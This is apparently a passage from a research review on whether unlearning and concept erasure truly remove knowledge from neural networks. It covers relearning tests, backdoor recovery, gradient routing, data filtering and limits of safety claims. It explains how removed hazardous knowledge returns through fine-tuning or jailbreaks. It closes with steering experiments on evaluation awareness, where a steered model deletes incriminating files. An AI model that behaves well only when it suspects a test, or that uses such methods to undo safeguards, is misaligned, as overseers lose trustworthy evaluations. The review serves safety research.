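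Changing the question format is a simple way to check whether a model retains knowledge that it seems to have lost. Suslik and colleagues report that after CRISP removed a concept from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model's accuracy on open-ended questions about it fell from 67.1% to 4.8%. On multiple-choice questions with four options, accuracy fell from 84.4% to 36.9%, which is still above the 25% expected from guessing, so the model could sometimes recognise answers that it no longer produced.

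Probe scores from a network's hidden layers should be compared with those of a model that never learned the concept, rather than with chance. A classifier that has never seen a 3 may still represent 3s differently from other digits because they look different. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore trained five models from scratch without the digit and compared 14 unlearning methods with them. Almost every method reduced accuracy on 3s to 0.6% or less, but none of the approximate methods matched the retrained models on every probe. After gradient-based unlearning, a new output layer could relearn the digit more easily than it could in the retrained models. Projection edits erased more than retraining would have, but only at the edited layer. One layer later, the share of variance explained by a linear probe rose from 0.014 to 0.46.

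Probes can also miss knowledge that a language model stores in its weights but does not retrieve for a given prompt. Deeb and Roger point out that probes on RMU models fail to reach high accuracy, even though jailbreaks can still extract the supposedly forgotten answers.

Relearning tests check whether knowledge remains in the weights by training the unlearned model a little further and measuring what comes back. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models consistently regain much of what they had lost, and quickly. The simplest version of the test counts the training steps until the old accuracy returns. But Deeb and Roger note that the step count means little without a baseline, and training on the forgotten facts may simply teach them again.

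### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Had it been founded in 1949, a model trained in that world would have slightly different weights, and complete unlearning should remove any predictable difference. If Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method, this means

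I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. By this standard, a model that has learned always to avoid 1948 has not forgotten the date, because its avoidance gives the answer away.

We cannot calculate this quantity for a real network, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a relearning test. They choose facts that cannot be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. If the model gets the remaining facts right, it cannot have learned them from the retraining data. Retraining can still bring them back because unlearning hid all the facts together, so making some accessible may do the same for the others.

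Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions and questions on hazardous topics. Each set had 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. Unlearning used plain statements, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. Deeb and Roger focused on versions of each method that reduced the model's accuracy by at most 5% on the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

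The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on knowledge the model was meant to keep to 25%, accuracy on the years was still high after retraining.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because guessing already gives 25%. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%. That is 81% of the way from guessing to the original score, so most of the lost knowledge would still have been recovered.

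As a control, Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years and retrained an ordinary model, which had never seen these facts, on some of them. Its accuracy on the rest never rose above 31.2%. They then fine-tuned a model on all the birthdays and applied each unlearning method. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. If the original model scored close to 100%, accuracy after those two methods was about the same as the control's, so they may have removed the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than the original training does, which makes them easier to remove. If so, unlearning would look better on invented facts than on the knowledge people want to remove.

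In another experiment, they hid knowledge on purpose. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy, and then applied gradient difference to only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to be forgotten but stayed at 82% on those it was meant to keep. The first half was unchanged, so it must still have contained the knowledge, and retraining brought accuracy back to 83%. That is well above the control's 31.2%, so the test can detect hidden knowledge even when only some of the birthdays are hidden.

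A low score after retraining would not prove that the knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger warn that if each fact were hidden in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not recover the rest. The test also requires independent facts, so it does not work for a skill such as programming, where training on some problems improves performance on others.

Later researchers have adopted the test but don't always use the same score. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reports the accuracy after retraining minus the accuracy before it. An unlearning method that barely lowers accuracy will also show little recovery by this measure.

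### Models that never had the knowledge

We can test whether unlearning removed a skill by comparing how fast the model relearns it with how fast a model that never had it learns it. Lee and colleagues did this with two small language models of 100 million parameters, one trained on equal amounts of English and Korean text and the other on the English text alone. They trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically, which is the best result that unlearning through outputs could achieve.

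They then trained both on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned much faster. Since the two had started with almost the same outputs, its advantage must have come from something in the weights that did not show in the outputs. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the copying did not cause the advantage. The result was the same when the models relearned multiplication and division.

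The gap can be even larger for a backdoor, which makes an image classifier give an attacker's chosen label whenever a trigger, such as a small patch, appears in the image. Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted three kinds of backdoor, then used a projection edit at one layer to remove them, which cut the attack's success rate to between 1.5 and 7.8%. When the edit was at the last layer, a single training step on a small batch that included a few images with the trigger raised the success rates for the three backdoors to 97%, 100% and 76%. The same step on a clean model left the rate at 1 to 2%. One step was far too little to teach the backdoor, so the edited network must have kept nearly all of it in the layers before the edit.

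The probe results show why even a conclusive-looking score needs a control. A new output layer trained on the features just before the edit responded to one of the triggers, a faint image blended into the picture, 100% of the time. But the same probe reached 58% on the features of a clean model, so a classifier could pick up more than half of that apparent memory without ever having had the backdoor.

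*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) compared image classifiers that had unlearned one class of image with ten models retrained without that class. The researchers trained each model on five images from the missing class and counted the passes through them (epochs) until it recognised at least 90% of new images of that class. The similarity column measures how similarly the models represent images of the missing class, with 1 as the maximum.

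| Method | Similarity to retrained models | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0.80 | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 0.60 | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 0.63 | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0.09 | 0 of 3 | not reached | not applicable |

Before this test, all four unlearned models recognised almost none of the forgotten images. SSD and POUR-D then relearned the class faster than the retrained models did and kept much more of their accuracy on other classes, which is good evidence of leftover knowledge. SCRUB relearned the class fastest, but its accuracy on every other class had dropped to zero. It may have learned to give the forgotten label to every image, which requires no leftover knowledge of that class.

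Yong and colleagues' results do not show a simple relation between how much an unlearned model differs internally from retrained models and how fast it recovers the erased class, though they argue that such differences lead to faster recovery. The Amnesiac model was least like a retrained one but never recovered the class. The POUR-D model was closest to a retrained one but recovered sooner than the SSD model. Three runs per method are too few to say much about the ranking. But a model can clearly differ from a retrained one because unlearning damaged it, and not only because it retains knowledge of the class.

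Relearning can reveal leftover knowledge without showing where in the network it is. *Lost but not erased* (2026) studied this problem in speech models that had switched from one language to another and forgotten the first. The experimenters swapped groups of layers between these models and comparison models, and measured which groups made relearning faster. Suslik and colleagues instead tested whether editing a particular part of the network, where they suspected the knowledge remained, would make relearning harder.

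### A carrier in the token embeddings

Before the first layer, a language model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which is the starting value of the residual stream. The embedding for *Hogwarts* probably already encodes something about wizards and schools. Methods for erasing knowledge have mostly edited the MLP layers and left the embeddings unchanged. Suslik and colleagues argue that a model can use the information left in the embeddings to rebuild the erased concept.

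The EMBER method breaks the embeddings into directions that small groups of tokens share. It keeps the directions that occur mainly in text about the target concept, and another AI model checks that they fit the concept. EMBER then subtracts the part of each affected token's embedding that lies along these directions, often subtracting somewhat more than the full amount. The edit changes the embeddings of at most 174 of Llama's tokens, or about 0.14% of its vocabulary.

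Suslik and colleagues erased 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter, baseball and uranium, from two models. They then fine-tuned each model on a few paragraphs about the erased concept. The table gives Llama's average multiple-choice accuracy on the concept, which was 84.4% before any edit.

| Method | After erasure | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
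| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

The two RMU rows are the most informative because the model scored about the same after erasure with or without EMBER's embedding edit, but the edit cut what the model regained through relearning from 47 points to 25. The lowest figure, 35%, comes from combining EMBER with edits to the MLP layers, so we should not credit the embedding edit alone. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B-it, adding EMBER lowered accuracy after relearning from 56% to 47% for RMU and from 55% to 42% for CRISP.

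These results fit the idea that the embeddings carried knowledge that earlier methods had missed. But they could also have occurred because scrambling the embedding for a word like *Hogwarts* stops the model from understanding questions that contain it, even if the rest of the network still holds the answers. To check whether the direction of the edit mattered, Suslik and colleagues edited the same tokens in other ways, with no edits to the MLP layers. EMBER alone lowered Llama's accuracy on the concepts to 45.8%, compared with 69.6% for replacing the embeddings with an average one and 76.9% for adding random noise. EMBER was therefore removing something specific to the concept, at least before relearning.

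EMBER also did little damage to other meanings of the same tokens. After EMBER helped erase Harry Potter from Gemma, the model could still describe Prince Harry. The damage was greater for words closely tied to the concept. After Valentine's Day was erased from Llama, the model repeated itself in a loop when asked for a romantic film.

EMBER edits English tokens, so the concept may still be accessible through words in other languages. It also leaves unchanged the matrix that turns final activations into words, because even small changes there badly harmed the text. Suslik and colleagues acknowledge that someone with access to the weights might use that matrix to undo the edit. We also do not know whether a Llama that had never read about these concepts would score above or below 35% after training on a few paragraphs about them.

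### Image generators

Concept erasure is also common in image generators, where companies may want to remove an artist's style, a cartoon character or nudity. Many methods edit the weights through which the text prompt influences the picture. *RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people can often recover the erased concepts with prompts written for that purpose, which suggests that such edits block the usual route from a word to its image but leave the generator able to draw it. Other methods leave the weights unchanged. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a concept's steering vector while the image forms, in proportion to how much of the concept is present. Without that step, the generator draws the concept as before. Wu and colleagues counted exposed body parts in images from a standard set of risky prompts, and steering methods reduced the count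 most. It fell from 612 to 83 with the best weight edit, to 24 with CASteer and to 13 with RASteer, their own steering method. A method can therefore get the best results on a test that looks only at the pictures while keeping the whole concept in the weights.

### Old knowledge or new learning

A model might also do well on a relearning test because it learns quickly, not because it retained the knowledge. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), one relearning method was tested on image classifiers that had never been trained on a particular class. On a dataset with 100 classes, it raised accuracy on the missing class from zero to between 47% and 95%, depending on the class, but on a dataset with ten classes it reached no more than 7.3%. A recovered accuracy of 70% could therefore be strong evidence of retained knowledge on the ten-class dataset and no evidence on the 100-class dataset.

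Feng, Xu and colleagues raise the same objection for language models in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025). They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 questions from a popular set about invented authors. The model was released before the questions were written, so it could not have known anything about the authors, yet its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations in the data. For example, if correct answers tended to be longer than wrong ones, a model could learn to pick the longest option. The set has ten questions about each author, so training on some may also have revealed the answers to others, unless the split kept all the questions about an author together.

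Feng and colleagues also found that the apparent recovery depended on how they scored the answers. When unlearned models had to pick a letter from A to D, fine-tuning restored roughly their original accuracy on questions about hazardous biology. When they compared the probabilities of the answer texts instead, the models recovered much less, especially those unlearned with a gradient-based method called NPO. Part of what returned may therefore have been the ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

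Even a prompt may add information. One type of test searches for a string of about 100 tokens that, when placed before each question, makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits, while the correct answers it produced on one benchmark would take about 1,430 bits to write down, so in principle the string could contain the answers. But the search used fewer than ten of the roughly 1,300 questions, and it is hard to see how the string could encode answers to the others. It seems more likely that such strings mostly make a model better at using knowledge it already has, or at handling the format.

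Feng and colleagues also cite a result that their objection doesn't explain well. Łucki and colleagues used RMU to lower a model's accuracy on the biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set then raised it to 62.4%. Five examples cannot teach a model the answers to more than a thousand questions, and they give it little from which to learn statistical tricks. Feng and colleagues accept the recovery as a sign of weak unlearning.

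Learning the test format doesn't generally explain the recovery well either. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), training on text with the same sentence structure as the forgotten passages restored almost all of the forgotten material within about 24 steps. Training on text in the style of the test questions had a much weaker effect, though it should have taught the test format better.

However, training on a question format can help a model retrieve facts it has stored. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), models were trained on several ways of asking for a fact, using either the currencies of countries or capitals with wrong answers. They were then trained on plain statements about other capitals. The earlier training made them much better at retrieving these new capitals in several of the question formats. Deeb and Roger's test relies on this kind of transfer,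 in which training on some facts can make others easier to retrieve, but only if the model has stored them. This is also why Deeb and Roger were right to give the original model the same retraining before comparing it with the unlearned model.

The reply therefore weakens some results much more than others. It does not explain the backdoor that returned after one step or the faster relearning of Korean, because in both cases a model without the knowledge received the same training and did far worse. The evidence is less direct for facts from a large model's original training. Test-taking skill alone can't explain the 88% recovery rate unless the questions contain very strong clues. But to measure exactly how much of it is memory, someone would have to train a second Llama 3 from scratch without those facts.

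## Whether a concept can be kept removable by design

If removal fails because a network holds a concept in more than one place, then a network trained to keep the concept in one known place should lose it when we delete that place. Researchers have tested this by training networks this way, and in the best cases the deleted topic is about as hard to relearn as one the network never saw. But most of these experiments delete a broad topic from chosen weights, and the only one that deletes a single concept from a chosen direction uses a tiny network.

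### Reserving a dimension for red

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained autoencoders on colours given as amounts of red, green and blue. In each autoencoder, an encoder turned a colour into an activation of four or five numbers, rescaled to length 1, and a decoder rebuilt the colour from that activation.

The aim was to place red along the first dimension, v = (1, 0, 0, 0). Besides the usual reconstruction error, training penalised colours whose activations nearly coincided. For the few examples labelled red, it also added the penalty

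1 − z·v

where z is the activation. This is zero only if z points exactly along v. On average, only 83 of 96,064 training examples carried the label, and even pure red received it just 8% of the time. So few labels were enough because similar colours tend to end up close together, so the labelled reds pulled their neighbours along.

Fraser and Wielopolski then removed red in two ways. Suppression projects out the component along v while the network runs. Weight deletion permanently zeroes the weights that write or read the first number. The table shows how much each edit raised the mean squared error, which was close to zero beforehand.

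| Design | Edit | Red | Cyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored only | Suppression | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Anchored only | Weight deletion | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Other colours kept out | Suppression | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Other colours kept out | Weight deletion | 0.34 | 0.00 |

In the first design, deleting the weights ruined cyan as well as red. Training had also encouraged vivid colours to form a colour wheel in the first two dimensions, which presumably put cyan, the opposite of red, near −1 on the first dimension. Deleting a dimension removes both its positive and negative values. Suppression spared cyan, probably because the detailed formula in the paper's appendix changes only activations with a positive component along v. Ordinary projection would have removed cyan's component too.

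The second design added two penalties that applied to every colour, z₁² and max(0, z·v), where z₁ is the first number in the activation. These penalties were strong early in training, to push colours out of the first dimension, and the pull on red dominated later. Deleting weights then removed red without affecting cyan.

The errors for red are close to what we would expect if nothing of it remained. After weight deletion, the network rescales the small residue to length 1, so red comes out as an arbitrary colour, with an expected error of 1/3. After suppression, the activation is close to zero and the decoder outputs a default colour. If that default is mid-grey, the error is 1/4.

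Both interventions also increased the error on colours similar to red. The error grew with the square of a colour's similarity to red after suppression in the first design, and with the cube after weight deletion in the second. If red's similarity to itself is 1, a colour with a similarity of 0.5 would therefore have a quarter of red's error in the first design and an eighth in the second. These close fits come from models chosen for selectivity out of 60 training runs per design. Across all runs, weight deletion was less consistently selective than suppression.

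This is a weak test of the redundancy explanation. Weight deletion removed red even in the first design, where the problem was another colour sharing the dimension rather than spare copies of red. Judging by the layer sizes, even the larger network has only about 400 parameters, and everything passes through five numbers, which leaves little room for spare copies. Fraser and Wielopolski acknowledge that a transformer might bypass an anchored dimension through its residual connections. They also point out that deletion may leave a trace, since the encoder could produce unusually short activations for red before rescaling them. They leave open whether an attacker could use that trace to recover the concept.

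*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) proves that sharing has a cost for any linear edit. Suppose two concepts have unit directions with dot product ρ, and we want a matrix that preserves the first direction exactly and sends the second to zero. The matrix must then lengthen some activations by a factor of at least

1/√(1 − ρ²)

This is 2.3 for ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 for ρ = 0.99. If ρ is 1 or −1, no such matrix exists. Red and cyan seem to have been close to this case in the first design.

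### Confining a topic to chosen weights

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks part of the gradient for chosen examples so that they change only a designated part of the network.

Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the next word was *California*, they let the gradient pass through only the first number of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, adding a single value to that number steered the model's text towards California. Words such as *Oregon* and *Sacramento* had also become associated with that number, although the gradient was restricted only for *California*.

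Once one part of a network predicts a topic well, related examples produce smaller errors, so training is less likely to build the same feature elsewhere. This effect is called absorption. If this explanation is right, spare copies are not inevitable, and a copy built early in a known place can prevent others from forming.

The first removal experiments with gradient routing were less successful. Cloud and colleagues added neurons to a small model, routed the training updates from words in stories about forests and trees to those neurons, and then deleted them. When every such story was labelled, filtering the stories out of the training data made the model most resistant to retraining. Gradient routing did no better than RMU, the unlearning method that redirects activations, once the results were corrected for general damage to the model. When some labels were missing, however, gradient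 routing beat both.

In a larger model with 700 million parameters, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology to a small block of neurons. Deleting the block raised the prediction loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it damaged the whole model. They repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text and then retrained it on two biology papers. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology, compared with 0.03 on web text. Some of the effect was therefore specific to the topic, but most of the initial increase did not last.

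Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method with selective gradient masking (SGTM) in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer for biology. Training on biology articles changed only these weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they deleted the reserved weights and fine-tuned the model until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model did.

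| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Training without biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Training without biology and related articles | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The ordinary model learned biology from about 137 million tokens, and the SGTM model needed two-thirds as much text to relearn it, which looks more like learning the subject again than recovering knowledge it still had. The SGTM model's slightly worse general ability may explain part of its resistance to relearning, but later in fine-tuning it relearned biology at about the same rate as a filtered model that started with equal general ability. SGTM needed 5 to 6% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same performance on other subjects.

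Shilov and colleagues also measured how much of a topic leaks into the remaining weights when some examples have no label. They trained a bilingual model to keep Spanish removable but left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on about one million Spanish tokens. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The unlabelled Spanish had mostly changed the reserved weights, as expected from absorption.

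In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe GRAM, a method that gives each topic its own small module beside every MLP layer. They trained a model of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A text on one of these topics always updated that topic's module but updated the shared weights only half the time. To remove a topic, they switched off its module.

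They then fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from each removed topic. GRAM resisted this fine-tuning about as well as data filtering did, whereas MaxEnt, an unlearning method, lost most of its effect. Filtering requires a separate training run for each combination of topics, so the five versions in this experiment took five times as much compute as one ordinary model. GRAM produced all five in a single run that used about as much compute as an ordinary one, with at most 10% more active parameters in the MLP layers.

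GRAM was also more robust to missing labels than filtering. Roland and colleagues express performance as the share of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss. With half the data labelled, this share for removed topics was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. A lower share means better removal, but even perfect removal would not give zero, because general knowledge of language helps a model predict text on a topic it has never seen.

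Roland and colleagues found that removed topics became harder to recover by fine-tuning as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But they used the same amount of fine-tuning text at every size, so larger models received less fine-tuning relative to their original training. They also trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

Scaling a module's contribution from zero to one gradually restored performance on its topic to the ordinary level without changing general performance. The same adjustment can therefore add or remove a topic in this model, at least as measured by prediction loss. It can't do both in ordinary networks because training has not kept the topic out of their other weights.

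Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, used SGTM to test the effect of sharing more directly. They trained six models, each with SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training. More SGTM made the activations for biology and other subjects easier to tell apart. They then applied three unlearning methods to each model instead of deleting the reserved weights. Under both RMU and a gradient-based method, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much performance on other subjects as the ordinary model did for the same rise in biology loss. Under the third method, the ordinary model lost 1.3 times as much as the most separated models, but the error ranges overlapped.

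This result supports the idea that sharing makes selective removal harder. But SGTM also concentrates biology knowledge in a few weights, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of sharing from the effect of location. The experiment also measured only damage to other subjects and did not test resistance to relearning.

### Never teaching the topic

The surest way to avoid spare copies of a concept is to leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for knowledge related to biological weapons, training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used a small classifier in the last phase of training to restore harmless documents that the list had caught.

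Filtering added less than 1% to training compute, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on the missing topic for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training withstood. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to change the direction of its activations on harmful text, much as RMU does. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

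The original multiple-choice questions could have given a misleading result, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives.

Filtered models still did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Filtering had removed the stored facts but not the general ability to read and reason about biology. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using such a passage, but no defence resisted fine-tuning combined with one.

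Filtering a topic out of the training data is inflexible, because developers must choose the topic before training and cannot restore it later without further training. Since the filtered model never learns the topic, it gives us a standard for judging methods that try to remove a concept from a network, but filtering does not itself test whether such removal is possible.

### Copying the outputs into new weights

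Distillation starts from a finished model. As the last section described, a bilingual model trained to imitate an English-only one still relearned Korean quickly, while a new network trained on the same outputs did not. Lee and colleagues then replaced the English-only teacher with models that had unlearned a skill by ordinary methods. New networks trained to copy these teachers relearned the skill much more slowly than the teachers themselves, sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

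The result depends on the teacher, the model that the new network copies. In the arithmetic test, the model trained with RMU scored 62% on addition and subtraction, which it was meant to keep, and 6.8% on multiplication and division, which it was meant to forget. The model trained with MaxEnt scored 80% and 1.3%. The network that copied the RMU model was also less resistant to relearning than the one that copied the MaxEnt model.

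Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper method called UNDO, which only partly destroys the old weights. If θ is the unlearned model's weights and N a set of random weights, UNDO starts from

(1 − α)θ + αβN

and trains this damaged network to copy the unlearned model. The number α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the amount of noise. Raising α made relearning slower but the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of filtering with 60 to 80% of the compute, and it required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

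Relearning slows down as UNDO destroys more of the old weights. This is good evidence that the knowledge left after unlearning sits in those weights, and it also suggests why unlearning takes much less compute than robust removal. Unlearning keeps almost all of the old network, including any remaining knowledge of the topic.

The loss of ability was larger in a more realistic test on Gemma-2-2B. UNDO made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 4.88 points on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training did.

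### Training with the concept projected out

Researchers can also project a subspace out of a model's activations throughout fine-tuning. As an earlier section described, Nadaf prevented emergent misalignment this way, whereas the same projection after fine-tuning removed only part of it. The subspace overlapped with the direction for the model's usual assistant behaviour (a cosine similarity of 0.57), but misalignment stayed at 0% when Nadaf removed this overlap from the subspace first. This suggests that the projection did not work just by disturbing the assistant behaviour in general. Projecting the subspace out of the weight gradients instead had no effect, so it had to be missing from the activations while the model learned.

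The model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data, which would be a real cost if the task were useful.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) used a milder constraint, which discouraged fine-tuning from strengthening a small set of features that control misalignment. This reduced misalignment by up to 95% across six kinds of training data without harming performance on the intended task. But misalignment came back with prolonged fine-tuning, and the evidence was consistent with the model using other features or layers instead.

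*LEACE* suggests applying linear erasure at every layer while a network trains, but leaves open whether the network would then learn to encode the concept nonlinearly. There is a clear reason to expect this, because if gender helps predict the next word, training rewards any way of passing it on. That includes differences that leave the class means equal, which linear erasure doesn't remove.

The return of misalignment in *BLOCK-EM* does not show that the model switched to a nonlinear code, because the other features could be ordinary linear directions that the constraint did not cover. By contrast, no other route emerged in Nadaf's model during fine-tuning, although the projection covered only a few layers. A direct test would require training a network with LEACE at every layer and then searching its activations with nonlinear probes, and no one seems to have done this.

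A stronger eraser might not solve the problem either. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) found in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* that hiding a concept from one kind of nonlinear classifier does not hide it from other kinds. A network trained under such a constraint might therefore learn to encode the concept in a way that the chosen classifier misses.

Gradient routing may avoid this pressure because it reserves part of the network for the concept. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits, routing 0 to 4 to one half of the activation and 5 to 9 to the other, with a penalty that kept activations small. A separate nonlinear decoder using the second half could rebuild the digits 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The network could already rebuild those digits from the first half, so encoding them in the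 second would have improved its reconstructions little. Applying LEACE at every layer would leave no such reserved part for a concept the network still needs.

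## What a safety claim based on removal can guarantee

A developer who reports that a model "no longer has" a dangerous concept might mean only that a linear probe failed to detect it on one dataset, or that nobody could recover it even by retraining the model. To tell these claims apart, we need to know which data the developer used, which methods of detecting the concept no longer work, which layers the edit covers, what access an adversary is assumed to have, and whether the result holds after further training.

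### What the claim has to specify

An edit that works on one dataset may fail on another, so a safety claim needs to specify the data distribution it covers. It also needs to state the sample size. If a test of 100 independent prompts finds no failures, the true failure rate on similar prompts could still be about 3%.

A claim that a concept has been removed might cover all linear probes, or only the few nonlinear networks that the researchers trained to look for it. Researchers also keep developing new ways to read activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions revealed traits of the user, such as gender, that the model could infer from context.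 A reader like this might still recover a concept even after a proof that no linear probe can.

Later layers can recompute a concept removed from earlier ones, so a developer should state which layers and token positions the edit covers and where they tested for the concept afterwards.

An adversary who can only send prompts has to find an input that gets around the edit. Someone with the weights can delete a projection step from the code, train new probes or fine-tune the model. If the claim covers further training, it should state the amount and type of data and compare the result with that of a model that never had the concept.

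The table places four approaches on these points, using the evidence from earlier sections.

| | Data | Readers | Layers | Adversary's access | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear guardedness | Only the data used to fit the edit | All linear probes, judged by convex loss (proved) | Only the edited layer | Anyone with the weights can skip the edit | No guarantee |
| Nonlinear erasure | Data like the test set | The probes that researchers tried | Only the edited layer | Anyone with the weights can skip the edit | No guarantee |
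| Unlearning | The topics and question formats tested | Usually just the model's own answers | Hidden layers may keep the concept | Often stops ordinary prompts, but some jailbreaks work | Short training often restores the knowledge |
| Data filtering | Whatever the filter catches | Any reader, for facts the model never learned | All | Holds even with the weights, but a prompt can supply the facts | Resisted about 300 million tokens in one study |

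Linear guardedness is the only one of the four with a general proof, and its guarantee is the narrowest. Data filtering does best in the last two columns, but that result is experimental and applies only to the amounts of training that researchers tried.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in public models that had unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge with the same neuron in the original model. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Where unlearning generalised well, they describe the mechanism as similar to a backdoor, which presumably means that some neurons respond to the topic and switch the answers off. Such a model might support a safety claim about people who can only send prompts, but not about people who have the weights.

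### Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has edited internal representations as part of its safety testing. It was concerned about evaluation awareness, in which a model shows signs of treating its situation as a test. If a model behaves well only in situations that look like tests, its test results will overstate how well it behaves elsewhere.

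Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments with 14 vectors related to evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and another a real one. The researchers steered against one vector at a time, at every token position, while the model responded to scenarios where it could misbehave.

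| Scenarios | Responses that mentioned a test, before steering | Misaligned actions before steering | Misaligned actions after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, steering against any of the 14 vectors reduced how often the model mentioned testing, but many of the vectors caused few or no misaligned actions. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios.

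As a control, the researchers steered along ten random autoencoder features on the honeypots. This caused no misaligned actions, so the largest effects are unlikely to be a general result of disturbing the model. The control is weaker for the vectors from prompt pairs, because their lengths varied and the random features matched only the other features in strength.

In one honeypot, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files. After the researchers steered against the difference between "testing" and "conversation", it deleted them without discussing whether it should. Anthropic suggests steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have impaired its reasoning. The steering vectors might also have represented both evaluation awareness and a tendency to behave well, which Anthropic considers less likely but cannot rule out.

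These experiments all used steering, which leaves the concept in place, so they don't show how the model would behave without any concept of being tested. Steering away from "fictional" also pushes the model towards "real", rather than leaving it with no information either way. A model steered this way may still be a useful comparison, because the aim is to predict how the model behaves in real use.

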